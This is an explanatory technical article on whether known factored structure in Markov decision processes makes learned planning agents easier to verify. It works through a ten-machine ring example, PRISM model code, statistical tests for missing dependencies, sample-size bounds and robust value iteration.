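# Whether known factored structure makes learned planning agents easier to verify

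## Factored models, learned planners and what it means to verify one

A factored model describes a system by many variables, each of which depends directly on only a few of the others. Planning researchers have used such models since the 1990s for systems with too many states to list. A learned planner is an agent that chooses actions by looking ahead, using a model, a value function (the expected future reward from each state) or a policy learned from data. Verification means showing, by proof or by a bound with stated confidence, that the agent's policy meets a written property in a given model. When people know which variables depend on which, they can build that knowledge into the planner, in the hope of making it easier to verify than one trained end to end as a single neural system. Whether this works depends a good deal on the kind of planner and on what "easier" means.

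### The model and the policy

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), the chance of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this Markov property belongs to the model, not the system. If a machine is more likely to fail in the first few steps after a repair, a modeller can restore the property by adding "steps since repair, up to five" to the state, though this increases the number of states.

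A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability for each transition between them.

A flat model treats every complete state as a separate item. A factored MDP instead makes the state a list of variables x₁, …, xₙ and gives each variable its own small table of transition probabilities. The inputs to a variable's table are its parents, meaning the present variables and actions on which its next value directly depends. A dynamic Bayesian network is the graph, with its tables, that records all of this. It shows every variable twice, once now and once at the next step, with an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences. The probability of a whole next state is then a product:

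P(s' | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ' | parents of xᵢ)

The product is correct only if the next values are independent of one another given the present state and action. Boutilier and colleagues give a counterexample in which an office robot carries coffee and mail, and when it loses the coffee it sometimes loses the mail in the same step. Adding an arrow from coffee to mail within the next time step fixes this, because the mail table then takes the new coffee value as another input. The model stays factored, but the mail table is somewhat bigger.

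### Ten machines in a ring

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) uses an example that has since become a standard test problem. An administrator looks after a network of computers and earns a reward at every step for each one that works. In one version, ten machines form a ring, and each is either working or failed. A machine's next state depends on its own state, its predecessor's state, and whether the administrator reboots it. The administrator can reboot at most one machine per step, so there are eleven possible actions, including doing nothing.

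In the table that Guestrin and colleagues print, a rebooted machine works at the next step with probability 1. For a machine left alone the chances are these:

| Machine now | Predecessor now | Chance of working at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| working | working | 0.95 |
| working | failed | 0.475 |
| failed | working | 0.0475 |
| failed | failed | 0.0238 |

Suppose machine 1 has failed, the other nine work, and the administrator reboots machine 1. The chance that all ten work at the next step is 1 × 0.475 × 0.95⁸, or about 0.315. The factor 0.475 is for machine 2, because its predecessor, machine 1, is still down during the step in which it is rebooted.

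Ten machines with two conditions each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. For every pair of state and action, someone has to supply the flat model with a distribution over 1,024 next states. Each distribution must sum to one, so 1,023 of its entries are free, and with 11 actions the model has 1,024 × 11 × 1,023 = 11,523,072 free numbers. In the factored model, each machine has a table with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows, one for each combination of its own condition, its predecessor's condition and whether it was rebooted. Each row has one free number, so the whole ring needs 80.

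With twenty machines, the flat count passes 23 trillion and the factored count is 160. *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026) motivates the step from an MDP to a factored MDP by noting that the flat model's size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The factored model grows in proportion to the number of machines, but only while each machine has few parents. If one machine depended on all ten machines in the smaller example, its table would need 2,048 rows.

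Factoring also shrinks models that are less regular than the ring. The office robot of Boutilier and colleagues has six features and 400 states. For the simple policy of always moving counterclockwise, the full transition matrix has 160,000 entries, while the factored version has 66. When the robot also delivers coffee, more variables affect one another and the factored version grows to 118 entries.

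All these savings apply to the model. Value functions and policies need not factor even when the model does, and Guestrin and colleagues warn that finding an exactly optimal policy may remain intractable even when the model is compact.

### Three kinds of learned planner

People can give a planner a great deal of structure or almost none, and what they give it largely determines what a verifier can use.

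Some planners use an explicit model in which people specify the variables and their parents, and the planner estimates the probabilities from data. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025) take this approach in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*. Their algorithm counts how often each variable took each value under each setting of its parents. Around each resulting estimate, it builds an uncertainty set of the transition probabilities that the data have not ruled out at a chosen confidence level. It then looks for the policy with the best robust value, which is the performance a policy is guaranteed to reach under the worst probabilities in the set. The same calculation therefore produces both the policy and its guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues set the confidence that the true model lies inside the learned sets at 0.9999 in their experiments.

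A second group of agents learns only the policy. People write the full rules of a simulator, and a neural network trains inside it. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trains a network to order blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The state lists the day of the week, the pending orders and the stock at each remaining shelf life, and the network outputs an order size. AlphaZero, the program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself, also belongs to this group. Its search runs on the true board position, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a game engine could compute the next position exactly.

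End-to-end planners use neither written rules nor named variables. The best-known is MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. One learned function turns past observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state. Training adjusts all three together, solely to make the predicted rewards, policies and values accurate. As a result, Schrittwieser and colleagues write, the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

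The approach performs very well. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 inside a learned model of the video game Minecraft. Without practising in the game itself, the agent obtained diamonds, a task that requires more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, chosen based on raw pixels. A factored model over those pixels would need the parents of each one, and writing them down by hand seems impractical.

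The hidden, or latent, state makes verification difficult. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that this state need not correspond one to one with the true state of the environment. A property such as "never more than three machines down" is about machines, but a latent state has no entry labelled "machine 4". Predicting the latent state accurately does not show that it represents the environment. In Zhu's extreme case, an encoder maps every history to the same constant, so the next latent state can be predicted perfectly but contains no information. Zhu adds that language models can learn an implicit model of the world from predicting text, though ordinary pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions.

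Guarantees are possible for such planners. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) describes a controller that plans in a latent model learned from images and comes with calibrated probabilistic safety guarantees. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, calls for agents that build a symbolic abstraction alongside their predictive model, so that formal tools can be applied to the abstraction. An abstraction here is a smaller model that groups states together and allows every behaviour of the original, and possibly others.

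### What a verification contains

Verifying a planner requires a property, a model of the environment, a policy and a method. In Gross's platelet study, the property concerns the probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps. The model is the written MDP of the blood bank, the policy is the trained network, and the method is probabilistic model checking with the program Storm.

Model checking automatically computes whether a model satisfies a property, or the probability that it does. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) describe how users state properties in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens over time. One of their examples requires that a server have at most a 0.02 probability of taking more than a second to respond. For the ring, a user might require a probability of at least 0.99 that at most three machines are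 down at any time in the next 200 steps.

Gross's tool starts from the initial state, obtains the network's order for that state, adds every state that could follow, and repeats until no new states appear. This produces a Markov chain of only the states the policy can reach. From that chain, Storm computes a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps and a 1.1% probability of a full store, which risks waste.

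A network can also be verified by itself, without a model of the environment. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification, in which the verifier checks whether the network ever selects an unsafe action for a given region of inputs. The tools for it are the most mature in the field. But a policy's actions affect which states it meets later, and Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run.

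In the ring, "if exactly one machine is down, reboot it" is a property of the policy alone, so a verifier can confirm it by checking ten states. But even after that reboot, the failed machine's successor still has a 52.5% chance of going down. Whether failures spread around the ring faster than one reboot per step can stop them depends on the transition probabilities as much as on the policy, so verification has to cover the closed loop of policy and environment.

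*Trustworthy AI* (2020) includes the environment in its statement of the verification task. Traditional verification shows that a model M satisfies a property P. For systems that react to their surroundings, engineers often add a model of the environment, E, which makes the system closed and the assumptions explicit. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) likewise treats environment modelling as a separate challenge from modelling the system, specifying the property and finding a computational engine.

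Every guarantee is therefore relative to a model. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) requires assurance that a system satisfies its specification "with respect to the world model". *Quest for correctness*, a model checking lecture from RWTH Aachen, states that any such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". Gross's 2.9% is exact for a blood bank whose daily demand follows the distribution in the model, but the figure would be different for a real blood bank with a different demand pattern.

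Ordinary software has this problem in a milder form. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) observes that programmers define correctness against a fixed, known model of the machine, whereas robots and similar systems act in surroundings that their designers know at best partially. Schnitzer and colleagues account for part of that ignorance by learning the probabilities with uncertainty sets. Their figure of 0.9999 covers errors in the probability tables but assumes that the list of parents is correct, which it may not be.

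### Four meanings of "easier to verify"

The claim that known structure makes a planner easier to verify can mean that the check needs less data, that it needs less computation, that people can read the result, or that they have fewer assumptions to trust. One of these can be true without the others, even within a single experiment.

The case that factored structure reduces the data a learner needs looks strong. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, Schnitzer and colleagues gave a flat learner 1,000,000 sampled trajectories and noted the performance it could guarantee. Their best factored method reached the same guarantee with 60,000. This saving matters only where someone has to estimate the model. Gross wrote down the blood bank's probabilities, so there was no model to estimate.

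Giving each variable its own uncertainty set saves samples but makes the worst case harder to find, because the combined set of possible transitions is then in general non-convex. On an aircraft model with 11,153 states, Schnitzer and colleagues needed about 2,536 seconds to solve the problem exactly by enumeration. A conservative approximation gave the same value, to the two decimals they report, in 44 seconds. A compact model doesn't guarantee a quick check either, since the ring's 80 numbers describe 1,024 states and a policy may visit all of them.

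An engineer could read the ring's eighty numbers in an afternoon and dispute any that looked wrong, which nobody can do with MuZero's hidden state. But a readable model may be paired with an unreadable policy, as in the platelet study. Gross had exact probabilities for the network's behaviour but still had to remove input features and rerun the model checker to find out that the network's decisions depend mainly on the age of the stock.

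A factored model needs more assumptions than a flat one. The flat model of the ring assumes that the ten machines' conditions and the chosen action are enough to predict the next step. The factored model also assumes that eight of the ten machines have no direct influence on any given machine's next state, which makes eighty extra assumptions over the whole ring. It further assumes that machines don't fail together for a shared reason such as a power cut. An end-to-end planner can run without these eighty assumptions, but verifying a property about the machines means assuming a link between the planner's latent state and the machines, which is considerably harder to write down.

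## Writing down the structure and testing it against data

An engineer who draws the ring's graph makes the eighty extra assumptions by leaving out arrows. Some of these omissions follow from the wiring. The engineer can check others against logs, but this takes a lot of data, and the usual tests don't detect some mistakes.

### Choosing variables and parents

The modeller can start from the property to be verified. If the requirement is that at most three machines are down, the state needs a variable for each machine's condition. The modeller then adds whatever directly influences those variables, then whatever influences the additions, and stops when there is nothing new to add.

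*Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, 2013) describes two ways to shorten the list of variables. One is to remove any variable that has no chain of arrows leading from it to something that matters for the goal. The other is to remove any variable that no sequence of actions could change, and fix it at its initial value. In the paper's example, a factory that starts without the material for parts P4 and P5 can never assemble them into P6, so the variables for all three can be removed.

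A variable's parents often follow from physical layout. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping in Factored Environments* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) gives the example of three rooms with temperatures T₁, T₂ and T₃. Room 1 shares a wall only with room 2, so the next value of T₁ depends on T₁ and T₂, and measurements taken at any value of T₃ help to estimate it. In a computer network, the parents follow from which machines are connected by cables. In software, they follow from the interface. A function that receives two sensor readings can't respond to a third unless the third reaches it some other way, such as through shared memory.

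These arguments depend on the length of the time step. Heat from room 3 has to pass through room 2 first, so its effect on room 1 may be negligible over a minute and considerable over an hour. If the modeller of the ring merges two steps into one, machine 9 becomes a parent of machine 1, because a failure of machine 9 can bring down machine 10 in the first half of the long step and machine 1 in the second. The next values of machines 1 and 2 also become correlated, because both depend on machine 1's condition halfway through the step, which the merged model no longer records.

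When there is no wiring diagram, modellers ask experts to describe the structure. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, notes that small tables make this easier because experts don't have to list every combination of values. But experts still struggle to give the exact structure when there are many variables. Simão also describes a simulated steel plant where the existing rule for launching ladles of metal depended on the time since the last launch. A model that included only the ladles' positions could not express that rule. Adding the elapsed time can make the state space much larger, even though a new policy might not need it.

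### Dependence that holds only in some contexts

A list of a variable's parents shows which variables can affect it, but not under what conditions. In the factory example of Boutilier, Brafman and Geib, whether a part is dry affects the chance of painting it only if the part is mounted and still unpainted. They store this as a decision tree. A tree that tests "painted?", then "mounted?", then "dry?" has four leaves, while a full table over the same three parents has eight rows.

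The ring has a dependence of this kind. A rebooted machine works at the next step regardless of its predecessor's condition, so four of the eight rows in its table are identical, leaving five distinct rows.

Simão and Spaan use a notation from Alexander Strehl that covers such cases. A dependency function D takes the state, the action and a variable, and returns an identifier for the distribution that applies:

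P(s' | s, a) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ' | D(s, a, Xᵢ))

Situations with the same identifier share one distribution, and an observation of any of them counts towards it. For the ring, using five identifiers per machine reduces the eighty numbers to fifty. If the machines are all of one make, the modeller can also let all ten share the same five identifiers, so that every step in the log supplies ten observations. This adds the assumption that the machines are alike, which a single machine from a bad batch would violate.

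### From the graph to a model checker

PRISM is a model checker developed by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, and Storm also reads its input language. The language suits factored models, because each variable can have its own module. Here is part of the module for machine 1, where 1 means working, 0 means failed, and the labels r1 and r2 stand for rebooting machine 1 and machine 2:

```
module machine1
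  m1 : [0..1] init 1;
  [r1] true         -> (m1'=1);
  [r2] m1=1 & m10=1 -> 0.95:(m1'=1)   + 0.05:(m1'=0);
  [r2] m1=1 & m10=0 -> 0.475:(m1'=1)  + 0.525:(m1'=0);
  [r2] m1=0 & m10=1 -> 0.0475:(m1'=1) + 0.9525:(m1'=0);
  [r2] m1=0 & m10=0 -> 0.0238:(m1'=1) + 0.9762:(m1'=0);
endmodule
```

Each command has an action label, a condition, and the possible next values with their probabilities. The prime marks a next value. The parents are the variables to the left of the arrows, here only m1 and m10. The full module repeats the last four commands for the other eight reboots and for doing nothing.

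All ten modules have the same labels, so they move together, and PRISM multiplies their probabilities. Multiplying them assumes that the modules' moves are independent, but this assumption is not obvious from the file.

The property from the previous section allowed at most three failed machines over 200 steps, with probability at least 0.99. In PRISM it becomes a bound on the probability of reaching a bad state:

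```
label "bad" = m1+m2+m3+m4+m5+m6+m7+m8+m9+m10 <= 6;

P<=0.01 [ F<=200 "bad" ]
```

F<=200 means "at some point within 200 steps". If the model leaves the administrator's choices open, PRISM checks the bound for every policy, including one that never reboots anything. To verify a particular policy, the modeller has to build it into the model.

### Properties that list what the agent may change

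A probability bound depends on people saying in advance what counts as bad, and often they can't or don't think of it. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh instead write the property as a list of variables. Their robot has to turn off a switch, and on the way it might dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors. Some variables are free to change, such as the robot's own position, and some are locked. The robot hasn't been told whether the rest may change, so it treats them as locked until a person says otherwise.

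A safe policy never reaches a state in which a locked or unknown variable differs from its initial value. Zhang and colleagues find the best such policy with a linear program, which combines planning and checking in a single calculation. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. The program maximises Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), where r is the reward, subject to x(s, a) = 0 for every state with a forbidden change, plus constraints that keep x consistent with the transition probabilities.

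The robot may ask the person about unknown variables, and Zhang and colleagues want it to ask few questions. The quickest route crosses the carpet, and the alternatives involve two of the boxes and one door. The robot never needs to ask about a third box and another door, because no optimal route would disturb them whatever the answers. To find this out, the robot has to solve the planning problem repeatedly with different sets of variables locked. The four relevant variables have 16 subsets, and a pruning rule lets the robot skip 11 of them.

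In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same three researchers consider a robot that starts with no safe policy and asks questions until it finds one or proves that none exists. In one small example, there are two routes, one changing variables 1 and 2 and the other changing variables 1 and 3. Variable 1 is free to change with probability 0.5, and the others with probability 0.6 each. Asking about variable 1 first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a "no" rules out both routes. The more obvious approach, picking the most likely route and asking first about its most likely variable, takes 2.24.

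This kind of property uses a factored model directly, but the model must have the right variables. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person understands the variables and that the robot knows the complete model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes how a robot with an incomplete model may push a box over a rug and dirty it without detecting the harm. Treating every unknown variable as locked doesn't help with a variable that is missing from the model.

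### Testing for a missing parent

A factored graph normally depends on two assumptions, which Simão states separately. The first is that no parent is missing, meaning that once a variable's parents and the action are fixed, no other present variable changes the probabilities of its next value. The second is that there is no shared shock, meaning that the variables' next values are independent of one another given their parents and the action.

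To test for a missing parent, the engineer holds the listed parents fixed and varies something else. Suppose the engineer suspects that machine 6 affects machine 1. The engineer picks out the steps in which machine 1 and its predecessor, machine 10, both work and nobody reboots machine 1. In the model, machine 1 fails in 5% of these steps. The engineer then splits the steps by whether machine 6 is working. Suppose the true failure probability is 5% when machine 6 works and 8% when it is down.

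The usual approximation for the number of observations needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. At the 5% level with 80% power, z₁ is 1.960 and z₂ is 0.842, so the squared sum is 7.849. The square bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, and the denominator is 0.03² = 0.0009. The answer is 1,057 observations per group, or 1,055 if one rounds the z-values to two decimals.

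With groups of that size, a typical result would be 53 failures in one group and 85 in the other. The chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if the failure rates were equal, is then 7.94. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the test detects the dependence.

However, the ring has eighty excluded pairs. If the engineer tested all of them at the 5% level and the graph were correct, about four of the tests would give false alarms. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 80. This raises z₁ to 3.421 and the chi-square threshold to 11.7, so the result above is no longer significant. Keeping 80% power takes 2,445 observations per group.

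Both figures are for groups of equal size. If machine 6 is down in only a tenth of the relevant steps, the engineer needs about 6,900 such steps in total without the correction and 15,900 with it, compared with 2,114 and 4,890 for equal groups.

The correction more than doubles the data requirement, so where tables are small, someone verifying a policy may do better to skip it and accept some spurious arrows. A false alarm adds an unnecessary parent, which doubles one machine's table from eight rows to sixteen. Four false alarms on four different machines would take the ring from 80 numbers to 112, which seems a small increase. But if the test misses a parent, every later guarantee rests on a false assumption.

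Passing the test doesn't prove independence either. If machine 1 failed in exactly 5% of the steps in both groups of 1,057, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still extend about 1.9 percentage points either way. That interval is more useful to a verifier than a result of "no dependence found", because it shows how large an omitted dependence could be.

### Testing for a shared shock

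Here the engineer takes two machines, say 1 and 5, and selects the steps in which both machines and both their predecessors work and nobody reboots either machine. The engineer fixes the parents of both machines because a common parent would otherwise produce a correlation that the graph already explains. If the next values are independent, both machines fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, or about 25 times in 10,000 such steps.

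Suppose that a power cut brings both machines down in one step out of 200, and that each machine still fails 5% of the time overall. The probability of a joint failure rises to 0.0070, so the log should contain about 70 joint failures instead of 25. A test for a missing parent could not detect this however long the log, because each machine's own failure rate is unchanged. The ring has 45 pairs of machines to check.

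If the test fails, the modeller can add an arrow between the two next values, as with the office robot's coffee and mail, or add a variable for whatever causes the shock.

### What pairwise tests miss

Testing excluded variables one at a time can miss a dependence entirely when the variables act together. Suppose machine 1 fails with probability 0.08 if exactly one of machines 4 and 7 is down, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. If those two machines are each down half the time, independently, then machine 1 fails in 6.5% of steps whether machine 4 is up or down, and the same holds for machine 7. A one-at-a-time test would not reveal either dependence, however much data it used. In a ring where each is down a tenth of the time, machine 1 fails in 5.3% of steps when machine 4 is up and 7.7% when it is down, so the test can detect the dependence with enough data. To be safe, the engineer would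 have to test excluded machines two at a time, which means 28 pairs for each machine and 280 in all, and could still miss an effect that needs three machines.

Rare states are probably the bigger problem in practice. If a combination occurs once in a thousand steps, gathering a thousand observations of it takes about a million steps. The log also depends on who was running the system when it was recorded. A competent administrator seldom lets four machines fail at once, so the log has the least data on the states that the property is about.

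An agent that is free to experiment can collect the missing evidence itself. In *Active Learning of Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, Jonsson and Barto choose the exploratory actions expected to reveal the most about the graph. This is reasonable in a simulator or on a test bench, but few operators would let an agent take down machines in a working network to find out which ones affect each other.

### Learning the graph from data

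Early algorithms with performance guarantees took the graph as given. Kearns, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, assumes the arrows are known, so the agent learns only the probabilities. Strehl, Diuk and Littman (2007) removed that assumption in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs*. Their agent learns the graph while it acts, in one long run without resets, and they prove that it does so efficiently.

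The method needs a cap, d, on how many parents a variable can have. It treats every set of d variables as a candidate parent set. Once the true parents are fixed, adding other variables doesn't change the distribution, so the method tests each candidate by estimating the distribution with every other candidate set added in turn. If all the estimates agree closely, it accepts the candidate. If no candidate passes, or there are too few observations, it returns "don't know". Because it adds d variables at a time, it can detect joint effects that one-at-a-time tests miss.

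The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of machines. If each machine has three parents, nine machines give 84 candidate sets and 3,486 pairs of sets to compare. Thirty machines give 4,060 sets and more than eight million pairs.

Degris, Sigaud and Wuillemin (2012), in *Chi-square Tests Driven Method for Learning the Structure of Factored MDPs*, use a method that needs less computation. Their program grows a decision tree for each variable, starting with no dependencies and adding a split only when a chi-square statistic passes a threshold. On a very noisy problem with eight binary variables, raising the threshold cut the learned model from over 9,000 tree nodes to under 300 on the same data, and the smaller model led to a better policy. On two less noisy problems, raising the threshold at least halved the model's size and made the policy only slightly worse. They used a threshold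 of 7.88 in later experiments.

Those results are good if the aim is reward, but they are less reassuring for verification, because a high threshold discards weak dependences, and a dependence that hardly affects average reward may still affect the probability of a rare failure. Degris and colleagues also assume that there are no shared shocks, which lets them learn each variable's tree separately.

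### Given, learned and ignored structure compared

Simão and Spaan, in *Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement*, measured how much it helps to know the graph beforehand. Their learner has only a log of the behaviour of a policy already in use. It must propose a new policy that, with high probability, performs no more than a small allowed amount worse than the old one. Where the learner lacks data, it copies the old policy.

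They compared a learner that was given the graph, two learners that had to find it, and a flat learner that did not use it. One of the two used the method of Strehl, Diuk and Littman. The other, k-meteorologists, treats each candidate set of parents as a weather forecaster. It records the forecasters' squared prediction errors and, once two of them have disagreed often enough, discards the one with the worse record.

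On a toy stock market with three sectors of two stocks each, the learner that was given the graph needed about 50 trajectories of 40 steps to find the optimal policy. The k-meteorologists learner, which had to find the graph, needed 200, and the flat learner, which ignored it, needed 10,000. Results were similar for nine machines in a ring where each machine affects both neighbours. On this evidence, most of the reduction in data comes from the learner using the structure at all, and only a small part from people knowing it in advance.

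The exception was a taxi problem with just four variables, where the structure learners did slightly worse than the flat one. Simão and Spaan say this is because a dynamic Bayesian network is a poor fit for how those variables depend on each other.

With small logs, both structure learners missed many of the true parents in the stock market and the ring. The "don't know" answer protects the user by sending the learner back to the old policy. Simão and Spaan prove that their method is safe if the structure learner gives that answer whenever it can't be accurate, the cap on the number of parents is correct, and there are no shared shocks. In the experiments, they chose the learners' thresholds to use little data while keeping the behaviour safe, so the safety they observed is partly due to tuning.

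Another experiment, in Simão's thesis, used eight machines and an old policy that always took the second-best action. The flat learners never improved on this policy because the log held no examples of any other action in any given state. The factored learners improved on it by combining observations of the better actions from other states where the relevant parents had the same values. This is an advantage of factored models, but it depends on recommending actions in states where nobody has tried them. If the graph lacks an arrow that matters in such a state, the log contains no data to contradict the recommendation.

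## Estimating the probabilities and the data it takes

A correct graph still leaves the ring's eighty probabilities unknown. An engineer can estimate them by counting, but a guarantee has to allow for the possible error in those estimates.

### From counts to confidence sets

One row of machine 1's table covers the steps where machine 1 and its predecessor both work and nobody reboots machine 1. If the log has 1,000 such steps and machine 1 failed in 50 of them, the estimated failure probability is 5%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, which comes from the exact binomial distribution, is 3.7% to 6.5%.

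The other common method bounds a whole row at once. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For a row with a possible next values and n observations, the true distribution lies within a radius of

ε = √(2[ln(2ᵃ − 2) − ln δ] / n)

from the estimate, except with probability δ. Schnitzer and colleagues take this formula from a 2003 report by Weissman and others. Here a is 2 and δ is 0.05, so the radius is 0.086. An error in the failure probability counts twice, once for failing and once for working, so the failure probability can be off by half the radius, which gives 0.7% to 9.3%. This is about three times as wide as the Clopper-Pearson interval, because the radius depends only on the count and has to cover the noisiest case, a 50% chance of failure.

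A guarantee about the ring needs all eighty rows to be right. If each row had an independent 5% chance of lying outside its set, all eighty would be inside only 1.7% of the time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one row is outside is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are related. To keep that sum at 5%, the engineer gives each row an error probability of 0.05/80 = 0.000625, as in the Bonferroni correction in the previous section. Dividing the error this way requires little extra data because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

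### How many samples the ring needs

Suppose the engineer wants 95% confidence that, for every state and action, the predicted distribution over complete next states is within an L1 distance of 0.1 of the truth. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance, so no event at the next step would then have a probability that is wrong by more than 0.05. Solving the formula for n gives these counts:

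| | Flat model | Factored model |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions to estimate | 11,264 | 80 |
| Possible next values, a | 1,024 | 2 |
| Error probability for each, δ | 0.0000044 | 0.000625 |
| Radius for each | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Samples for each | 144,422 | 161,419 |
| Transitions in total | 1.63 billion | 6.46 million |

Each factored row needs a radius of 0.01 because the ten machines' radii add up, and their total must stay within 0.1. If the engineer replaces the estimated tables with the true ones one machine at a time, each replacement moves the joint distribution by at most that machine's radius. Schnitzer and colleagues prove this bound for L1 distance and for a wider family of distances. With this radius, each factored row needs slightly more samples than each flat state-action pair. Factoring still saves data because there are far fewer rows and each transition provides a sample for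 several of them.

The reboot rows determine the total for the factored model. Each machine has four rows in which the administrator reboots it, making forty in all, and the administrator can reboot only one machine per step. Collecting 161,419 samples for each of these rows therefore takes about 6.46 million steps. The other forty rows get their samples during the same steps.

The 1,024 possible next states account for nearly all of the flat model's count, contributing 710 of the 722 inside the formula's square brackets. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% therefore adds less than 1% to the flat count, bringing it to 1.64 billion. The same change adds 77% to the factored count, bringing it to 11.4 million.

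More structure reduces the factored count further. If the engineer knows that a rebooted machine's next state doesn't depend on anything else, estimating the five distinct rows per machine from the previous section takes about 1.5 million transitions. If all ten machines also share the same five rows, 106,000 transitions are enough.

Using Clopper-Pearson intervals helps about as much. A row where every reboot succeeds then needs only about 1,750 observations, instead of 161,419, for its interval to be narrow enough. The row with a 47.5% chance of working needs the most, about 130,000. If the engineer draws states and reboots at random, roughly 580,000 transitions give all eighty rows enough observations, without any extra assumptions about the machines.

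All these totals depend on the engineer being able to put the ring into any state and reboot any machine. A log from normal operation contains hardly any reboots of working machines. When a row has no observations, Schnitzer and colleagues allow every possible distribution for it, so the guarantee has to cover the possibility that rebooting a working machine always breaks it. This doesn't weaken the guarantee if the chosen policy never reboots a working machine.

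The totals also assume that the engineer decides in advance when to compute the guarantee. An engineer who recomputes it after every batch of data and stops when the answer looks good has more chances to be wrong. Splitting the 5% across 100 planned checks fixes this but raises the number of samples needed per row by 57%.

An error of 0.05 per step is also too large for the property the ring has to satisfy, which limits the chance of a fourth failure over 200 steps to 1%. The crudest analysis adds up the errors over all 200 steps, which gives a total of 10, although a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the total below 0.005 that way would take a radius 2,000 times smaller and four million times as much data. To get a useful guarantee from a realistic amount of data, the verifier has to compute how much the remaining uncertainty could affect the property.

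### Planning against the worst case

This calculation is called robust value iteration. It repeatedly updates a value for every state:

V(s) = maxₐ min_T [ r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s') V(s') ]

In this equation, r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and T ranges over every next-state distribution in the uncertainty set for s and a. The inner minimum selects the worst distribution for each action, and the outer maximum selects the action whose worst case is best. The same method works for the probability of reaching a goal or avoiding a failure. To check an existing policy, the engineer replaces the maximum with the action the policy chooses.

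If every true row lies inside its set, the policy does at least as well on the real system as calculated. With the error probabilities divided as above, this condition holds with probability at least 95%.

The result is somewhat pessimistic because the calculation takes the minimum separately for each state and action. Two states that use the same row of machine 1's table can get different failure probabilities for the machine, say 6% and 4%, although the real machine has only one failure probability for that row.

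### Why products of uncertainty sets are difficult

In a factored model, T is a product of one distribution per variable, which makes the inner minimum hard to compute. Schnitzer and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) illustrate the problem with two variables. Suppose two machines fail at the next step with probabilities p and q, where p is between 0.2 and 0.6 and q is between 0.1 and 0.3.

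At the low end of both ranges, the probabilities of both failing, only the first failing, only the second failing and neither failing are 0.02, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.72. At the high end, they are 0.18, 0.42, 0.12 and 0.28. The average of these two distributions is 0.10, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50. Under this average, the first machine fails with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.2. If they were independent, both would fail with probability 0.08, but under the average that probability is 0.10. Mixing two distributions in which the machines fail independently usually makes the failures correlated, as the shared shocks did in the previous section, so the mixture usually falls outside the set of independent distributions. That set is therefore non-convex, meaning it doesn't contain all the averages of its members, and standard linear programming can't search it directly.

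The vertex theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues avoids this problem. The expected value is linear in p when q is fixed, and linear in q when p is fixed, so the worst case always occurs with p and q each at an end of their range. The example has only four such combinations to check. For the probability that exactly one machine fails, the worst case is p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, which gives 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58.

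Ten machines have 1,024 combinations for every state and action. Variables with many values are worse, because a single set can have a huge number of extreme distributions. Schnitzer and colleagues construct a set over k values with at least as many extreme distributions as there are ways to choose half of the values. For twenty values, that is at least 184,756 extreme distributions, and two such variables have at least 34 billion combinations.

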